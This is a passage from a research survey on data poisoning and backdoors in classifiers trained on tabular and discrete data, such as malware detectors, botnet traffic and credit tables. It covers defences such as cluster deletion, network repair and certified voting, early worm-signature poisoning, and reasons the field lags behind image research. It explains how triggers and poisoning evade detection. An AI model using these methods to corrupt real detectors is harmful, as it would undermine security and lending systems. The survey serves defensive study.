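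The researchers tested that version with LightGBM on 60,000 EMBER files. The table shows attack success rates. "Independent" triggers use MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP values.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | No defence | Suspicious clusters deleted | Suspicious clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| Independent, 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Independent, 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
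| Greedy, 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Greedy, 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Greedy, 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |

Deleting the clusters worked even against the greedy trigger that Isolation Forest had missed, cutting the attack's success rate from 49% to 1.5% at a 4% poisoning rate. Patching made every greedy attack in the table stronger. But deletion led to more false positives, with 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless files flagged, compared with 1.7% to 1.8% for patching. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean 4,000 more false alarms per million harmless files scanned.

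The method also worked on a table of network traffic used for detecting the Neris botnet. With gradient boosting and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, deleting the last 20% of clusters reduced attack success from 51–88% to 0–6.5%. Severi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the defence could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger. This might scatter the poisoned files across several clusters, but it would probably weaken the backdoor.

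A company that buys a trained detector can't filter the data it was trained on. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repair such a model with a small set of clean files, though it applies only to neural networks. The defender first trains a new network on the clean files while forcing the average and spread of each layer's values to match those stored in the suspect network. The connections that change most during this training are the most likely to support the backdoor. The defender then adds a little noise to the suspect network and retrains it on the clean files, periodically adjusting those connections in the opposite direction from normal training.

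On EMBER, with a greedy trigger, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 99% to 15–18%. Ordinary retraining on the same clean files left it above 99%. On Android apps, the method reduced the success rate of *Jigsaw Puzzle* from 83–99.9% to 1–13%. The paper's abstract describes a reduction to "almost 0%", which fits only the best Android results. Some of the attacks that still succeed on EMBER may be evasion, which repairing a backdoor would not prevent.

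The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on the Android apps and from 99.0% to 96.5% on EMBER, where the number of errors more than tripled. In the main experiments, the defender also had clean files equal to 10% of the training set, although Nguyen and colleagues say 1% is enough. Selective Amnesia, a different repair method, makes a network forget everything by training it on random labels, then retrains it on clean data. When Severi's group tried it on the botnet data, 1% clean data did not stop the attack, and 5% reduced the attack's success rate only from about 65% to 30%.

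Merging rare values before training, as in the 2025 experiment by Tian, Kong and colleagues, also weakened a backdoor considerably.

### Checking for copies and sources

Simple comparisons between records could reveal some attacks. Grouping patient records by which values are missing would put all the records poisoned by the missingness backdoor together, and comparing files would expose the near-identical programs used to exploit antivirus labels. These checks are inferred from how the attacks work rather than from experiments. An attacker might avoid them by making the poisoned samples less alike, though this may make the attack less effective.

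Checking where data came from helps against a poisoned copy of a public table, because the developer can compare it with the official version. It helps much less with a threat feed, where the attacker wrote or altered the file and there may be no clean original to compare it with.

### Guarantees by majority vote

A certified defence gives each prediction a number, r, and a proof that no attacker can change the prediction by altering r or fewer items, which may be training rows or features. Measuring an attack by the number of altered items suits discrete data because it requires no distance between categories.

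The simplest certificates come from voting. Suppose the lender splits its training rows into 11 groups and trains a separate model on each. For one applicant, nine models predict "defaulted" and two predict "repaid". A poisoned row can affect only the model whose group contains it, so in the worst case each poisoned row switches one vote:

| Poisoned rows | Votes for "defaulted" | Votes for "repaid" |
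|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training row to a group, trains a classifier on each group, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each poisoned row can change only one classifier's vote. The number of poisoned rows a prediction can withstand is therefore half the gap between the top two vote counts, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. With a gap of seven votes, for example, the prediction is safe against any three poisoned rows.

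The number of models limits the guarantee. To withstand 6,000 poisoned files, as in Severi's experiments, the lead would have to be at least 12,000 votes, which requires at least 12,000 models. Dividing 600,000 training files among 12,000 models would leave each with only 50. Severi and colleagues note that on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 250 models could guarantee half of the predictions against only nine added or deleted rows. They also argue that certified defences reduce accuracy too much for malware detection, where companies can tolerate few false positives.

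Bagging trains each model on a small random sample instead of a fixed group, and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves a similar guarantee for it. If an attacker alters 10 of 10,000 rows and each model trains on 100 rows drawn at random, about 90% of the models train on no altered rows. A class that had 97% of the vote would therefore keep at least 87%.

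Neither guarantee covers a backdoor, because the attacker also adds the trigger to the test row, and every model sees that row.

### Adding noise to categories

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) extends bagging to backdoors by adding noise. The attacker may change up to s features in the test row and in each of up to r training rows. The defender trains many models on small random samples of the training rows, randomly switching some features to other categories in those rows and in the test row, and takes the most common prediction.

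The noise makes a triggered row and its original look more alike. Suppose the noise leaves each yes/no flag unchanged 80% of the time, and 95% of the models predict "malicious" for a program before the attacker adds a trigger. To keep the calculation simple, also assume the training data are clean.

If the trigger changes one flag, the noise gives that flag the trigger's value in 20% of the noisy copies of the original program and 80% of those of the triggered program. In the worst case, the 5% of votes on the original program that were "harmless" all came from copies with the trigger's value, which means a quarter of those copies were voted "harmless". On the triggered program, a quarter of 80% is 20%, so at least 80% of the votes are still "malicious" and the prediction is certified.

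If the trigger changes two flags, both have the trigger's values in 4% of the original program's noisy copies and 64% of the triggered program's. The original 5% of "harmless" votes could include all of that 4%, so in the worst case at least 64% of the triggered program's vote could be "harmless", and the guarantee no longer holds. To certify this prediction against two flags at the same noise level, the defender would need more agreement among the models. If the predicted label had 99% of the original vote, it would keep 84% in the worst case.

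More noise would make the two rows harder to tell apart but would also destroy information the models need, especially in sparse data. An Android app might have about 40 of 545,000 flags on, and randomly flipping 1% of the flags would switch on more than 5,000 false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested *BagFlip* on images and malware, and report that it was more effective against backdoors than earlier certified methods that work with any model.

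### Splitting the columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the columns rather than the rows among the models, a method they call Feature Partition Aggregation. Each model trains on every row but only its own features, so changing one feature can affect only one vote. The arithmetic is the same as in the lender's example, so a prediction with nine votes against two is safe against any change to three features, even if the attacker alters them in every training row and in the test row.

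Training each model on a separate group of columns and having the models vote suits a table whose columns come from different sources. If a credit agency supplies the missed-payment column and someone corrupts it, every row is poisoned, but only one model is affected. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee assumes the labels are correct. The defender also has to keep the one-hot columns of each categorical feature together. If "rents" and "owns" went to different models, changing an applicant's housing type could change two models' votes.

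Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tables, one of weather measurements and one of house prices in Ames, Iowa. For half of the predictions, the guarantee covered changes to at least four features in the weather data and three in the Ames data. The best earlier method covered one feature on each table and protected only against evasion. Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of classification accuracy compared with that method. Both tables involve predicting numbers, so these results don't show how large the guarantees would be for a classifier on categorical data. Splitting the columns also prevents any one model from learning how features in different groups interact, such as the extra risk when a borrower has both a missed payment and many loans.

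A guarantee of three or four features would cover Pleiter's triggers, which used one to three columns, but not the 17-feature triggers in Windows programs, the 30-feature triggers in Android apps and PDFs, or *CatBack*, which can change every column in the table.

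## Why have discrete data been studied less than images, and is that still so?

Researchers have studied poisoning far more on images than on tables, and they probably still do. But the earliest poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted programs that searched network traffic for strings of bytes, which are discrete data. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that image datasets and tools were easier to adopt. Tables also present obstacles that images don't, but similar obstacles haven't stopped research elsewhere.

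### How large is the gap?

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning from the previous 15 years and judged that the vast majority of the literature concerned computer vision. They catalogued about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences in that field. For computer security they cited only nine papers, five on spam filters, three on malware detectors and one on network traffic. These counts overstate the gap because they set out to cover computer vision in detail and other fields only briefly.

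Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) give a fairer count in *SoK*. They collected all the papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two well-known papers from elsewhere, making 183 in total. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of the nine conferences specialises in computer vision, but it supplied only 18 papers. Even if all 18 used those two datasets, the share among the rest would be about 70%. The share that used images of any kind is probably higher, since some papers may have used only other image datasets.

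Work on tables is much harder to count because researchers use different names for it. In 2023, Tian and colleagues called backdoor attacks on malware detectors "significantly understudied" and described five earlier poisoning attacks on such detectors. In 2025, Tajalli and colleagues wrote that "only a few works" dealt with backdoors in tables, and they also described five. They cite none of the attacks on Tian's list, although a detector trained on the EMBER malware dataset also takes tabular data as input.

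Evasion attacks on tables have had more attention than poisoning attacks. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers that introduce or apply evasion attacks. They also found that most researchers work within one application, such as fraud or network security, rather than on tables in general. The same habit makes the gap in poisoning research look somewhat wider than it is, because a search for "tabular data" will miss most of the malware research.

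### The first attacks were on discrete data

Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when three groups of security researchers published examples. Two of the groups, led by Roberto Perdisci and James Newsome, attacked programs that generate signatures for worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves across a network. A signature generator collects suspicious traffic, finds strings of bytes that every sample contains, and blocks any traffic that contains all of them, so each string works like a yes/no feature.

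In one of Newsome's attacks, the worm's author adds meaningless strings to every early copy. Suppose the worm needs two particular strings to work and the author adds ten more. The signature generator can't distinguish the necessary strings from the extra ones, so its signature requires all twelve. The author then releases copies with only nine of the extra strings, and the signature doesn't match them. The generator learns a new signature with eleven strings, and the author drops another. The worm can escape detection ten times before the signature contains only the two strings the worm needs.

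In 2008, Shobha Venkataraman, Avrim Blum and Dawn Song proved that no generator of this type can avoid such mistakes entirely. Suppose a worm needs n strings, and its author hides each one among r candidates that look equally plausible. The attacker shows the generator a sample with only half the candidates for the first string, but every candidate for the others. An attacker who can predict the generator's answer can choose the real string so that the answer is wrong:

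- If the generator will block the sample, the real string is in the missing half, and the generator has blocked harmless traffic.
- If the generator will let the sample through, the real string is in the half that is present, and the worm has escaped.

Either way, the generator makes a mistake and rules out only half of the candidates. With n strings and r candidates for each, the attacker can therefore force log₂ r mistakes per string, or n log₂ r in all. For two strings with 16 candidates each, that makes eight mistakes. This worst case assumes that the attacker controls what the generator receives and in what order, but it applies to any deterministic method of learning such signatures.

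Spam filters came next. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues sent a filter emails full of ordinary words so that it learned to treat legitimate mail as spam. The first defences, in 2008 and 2009, also came from security research. According to Cinà and colleagues, researchers first wrote poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem in 2012, for an attack that flipped labels.

Research on discrete data began about a decade before research on images, but research on images grew much faster once backdoor attacks appeared. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), backdoor research stayed mainly in computer vision after the first papers in 2017, then spread to text, audio, computer-aided design and wireless signals. That list does not include tables. The number of defence papers at the conferences that Abad and colleagues surveyed rose from 3 in 2020 to 51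 in 2023.

### Trees, validity rules and private data

Researchers have suggested several reasons for the gap, but the surveys and attack papers that discuss it don't test whether any of these reasons deterred research on tabular data. The evidence is indirect and shows only whether an obstacle exists and whether research went ahead despite it.

The most technical explanation is that tree-based models, popular for tables, have no gradient for an attacker to follow. This makes optimised attacks harder, but it can't have prevented simple ones. The worm attacks needed no gradients, and the first image backdoors used fixed patterns. Most defence papers still use simple, visible patches, according to Abad and colleagues. On XGBoost, random trigger values worked about as well as optimised ones.

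A related explanation, with slightly more support, is that many poisoning researchers study neural networks, which few people used on tables for years. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), for example, surveys only deep learning, so it leaves out boosted trees. Pleiter and colleagues took up tables because of new neural networks designed for them, and tabular foundation models prompted further studies in 2026. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the lack of neural networks caused the earlier neglect.

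Validity rules are another obstacle, because an attacker needs to know what a believable row looks like. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to features that can't change at all, such as a patient's blood group, in addition to the limits on values and the links between columns that constrain triggers. Anyone can see whether a picture still shows a cat, but judging whether a loan application makes sense requires knowledge of lending. Several groups have avoided these rules, which is good evidence that the rules shape what researchers do. Costa and colleagues kept only numerical columns because their method needs features that can take any value between 0 and 1. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature of a network connection in their evasion tests, and they acknowledge that real traffic might not be able to produce the resulting values.

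But the same rules apply to evasion, and Dyrmishi's group still found 53 papers on it. The rules may help explain why research on both attacks lags behind for tables compared with images, but they don't explain why poisoning has had less attention than evasion.

Medical records and working malware are also hard to share, which probably explains why backdoor experiments on patient records rely so heavily on MIMIC-III and why EMBER contains numbers instead of files. The idea that this difficulty explains the whole gap is a weak conjecture. The Adult census and Forest Cover Type tables had been public for about two decades when the first backdoor papers appeared, and neither is as sensitive as hospital records or as dangerous as live malware.

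### How visible is a change to a row?

A more specific complaint is that there is no agreed way to measure how noticeable a poisoned row is. Tajalli and colleagues distinguish imperceptible triggers from stealthy ones, which other papers often conflate. A trigger is imperceptible if neither a person nor a simple statistical check would detect it in the data. It is stealthy if it gets past defences, including those that examine the trained model, even if it looks strange in the data.

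Researchers have several ways to measure how noticeable a change is in images, text and speech. For images, some formulas approximate human vision to score how similar two pictures look. For text, researchers can measure how much less natural a sentence becomes, and for speech, how loud the added noise is compared with the voice. Tajalli and colleagues found no accepted equivalent for tables.

Pleiter and colleagues relied on judgement instead, choosing common values for their triggers because these should "intuitively" be harder to discover. But no clean row contained the whole combination, so anyone who counted combinations could find the trigger, even though each value was common.

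Tajalli and colleagues outline a score that would cover both aspects:

TIS = f(FLS, IF).

The tabular imperceptibility score (TIS) has two parts. Feature-level similarity (FLS) compares each value in the altered row with the original, and interaction fidelity (IF) measures whether the relations between features still hold. Changing an applicant's income from 2,400 to 2,500 would score well on FLS, but it would score badly on IF if the applicant's other details made 2,500 implausible. The proposal does not specify the function f or implement the score, partly because an expert may have to describe the relations separately for each table.

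Even a finished version of the score would only compare one altered row with its original, but a defender usually has no original and can see the whole table. In the lender's data, 3 borrowers live with family and have seven open loans, and the backdoor's 40 planted rows raise that number to 43. Each planted row would get the same score whether the attacker added one or 40. A measure designed for poisoning would also have to count how often a pattern repeats.

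Research on evasion has already produced measures that people can calculate. *TabAttackBench* scores the number of changed features, the distance moved, how much the changed features differ from their old values, and whether the change disturbs features that normally vary little. Each measure applies to a single row, and some are hard to compare between tables. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* warns that the number of changed features is meaningful only within one dataset. Four changes are a third of the columns in the version of the Adult table that Tajalli's group used, but a negligible share of Drebin's 545,000 flags.

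The lack of an agreed measure makes results on tables hard to compare, but it probably didn't cause the gap, because researchers have run thousands of experiments on images despite a similar problem. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) tested image backdoors on four datasets and three types of network, using many measures of stealth. The paper describes stealth as "inconsistently defined and measured", and an attack can look well hidden by one measure and obvious by another.

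### Benchmarks and borrowed tools

Poisoning research on images has also lacked a standard test. In June 2022, Cinà and colleagues found only a few software libraries for poisoning and few studies that compared attacks under the same conditions. But most image researchers used the same data, so a newcomer could download MNIST or CIFAR-10, add a patch to some pictures and compare the result with dozens of earlier papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had also published a large collection of models, each labelled as poisoned or clean, for image classification, object recognition and reinforcement learning.

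Studies of tabular data rarely have as many datasets in common as image studies do. Pleiter's and Tajalli's groups both used two datasets, forest cover and particle collisions, but Nassiri's group used neither. Preparing a table also takes more judgement than downloading a set of digit images. When Nassiri and colleagues cleaned a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, they found that 41% of its 1.77 million rows were exact duplicates. They also removed one feature because it alone could separate harmless from malicious traffic with 98.9% accuracy. Another group could reasonably make different choices and get different results from the same table.

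The best-supported explanation is that tools for images already existed, and researchers who turned to tabular data reused them. Tajalli's group imitated the *BadNets* patch and based the size of their version on the share of an MNIST image that such a patch covers. Both Tajalli's group and Pleiter's group tested defences that other researchers had developed for images.

Code is also easier to find for work on images. About 80% of the papers in Abad's survey, most of which are about images, came with source code. Tajalli's group wanted to compare their attack with a 2024 backdoor by Meng, Gong and Chen on models that predict whether people will click on advertisements. That backdoor gives the four most important features their rarest values. Meng, Gong and Chen had not published their code, and Tajalli's group could not reproduce the results.

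Convenience affects even studies of models that people normally use on tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisons random forests and linear support vector machines, neither of which needs images, but tests them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. The ease of using familiar data can explain that choice in a way that gradients, validity rules and privacy can't. One example doesn't settle the matter, and no one has surveyed researchers about why they chose their datasets.

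### Is the gap closing?

Research on tables and malware is growing. At least ten experimental papers from 2026 report poisoning attacks on models that use patient tables, program features, network traffic or other non-image data, as many as the earlier attacks listed by Tian and Tajalli combined. It is less certain whether the gap with image research is closing in relative terms, because image research has continued too and the conference count by Abad and colleagues ends partway through 2025.

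Six of the 2026 papers show where the new work is going:

| Study | Month | Data | Discrete features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Lie and Papernot | August | Windows programs and Android apps | Counts and yes/no flags |
| Xin and colleagues | September | Windows programs | Raw bytes |
| Utomo and colleagues | October | Windows programs | Flags, counts and hashed names |
| Alparslan | November | 30 public tables | No categories |
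| Costa and colleagues | November | Eight public tables | Some scores, but no categories |
| Nassiri and colleagues | November | Two tables of network traffic | No categories |

The malware studies use plenty of discrete data, but the three studies of ordinary tables leave out categorical features. Research on tables is therefore catching up with research on images faster than research on categorical data is. Tabular foundation models account for much of the new interest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, compares TabICL with XGBoost on 24 datasets under eight attacks, some of which poison the labelled rows. One that corrupts labels near the boundary between classes reduced TabICL's average accuracy from 88.8% to 87.7%, and XGBoost's from 86.2% to 84.0%. These losses are small, but the attack aims to lower overall accuracy, not to change the prediction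 for one chosen row.

Very little research covers tables made up entirely of categories. The click-prediction attack probably comes close to this case, since advertising data consist largely of categories such as the website and the type of device. Tajalli and colleagues ran an extra test on poker hands, where every column is the suit or rank of a card. With 2% of the hands poisoned, the attack succeeded between 97.5% and 100% of the time, although TabNet's accuracy on clean hands fell from 99% to 95%. The attack shifts each column separately, so it could produce a hand that contains the same card twice, which a defender could detect with one line of code.

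Health records also remain little studied. Backdoor experiments on patient measurements have so far covered only one hospital and one prediction task, and there is almost no poisoning research on insurance claims or diagnosis codes, which are mostly categorical.

Evidence from real deployments is scarcest of all. Cinà and colleagues cite an industry survey in which companies ranked poisoning as their largest concern about using machine learning, but the real incidents they list involve a chatbot that learned offensive language from its users, a search engine's suggested phrases, and mislabelled pictures in an image search, not tabular data. Tajalli's test on Vertex AI used a real commercial service, but the researchers poisoned their own data and trained their own models. There is still no public case in which investigators traced errors in a model used by a lender, hospital or insurer to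 rows that someone had poisoned in its training data.
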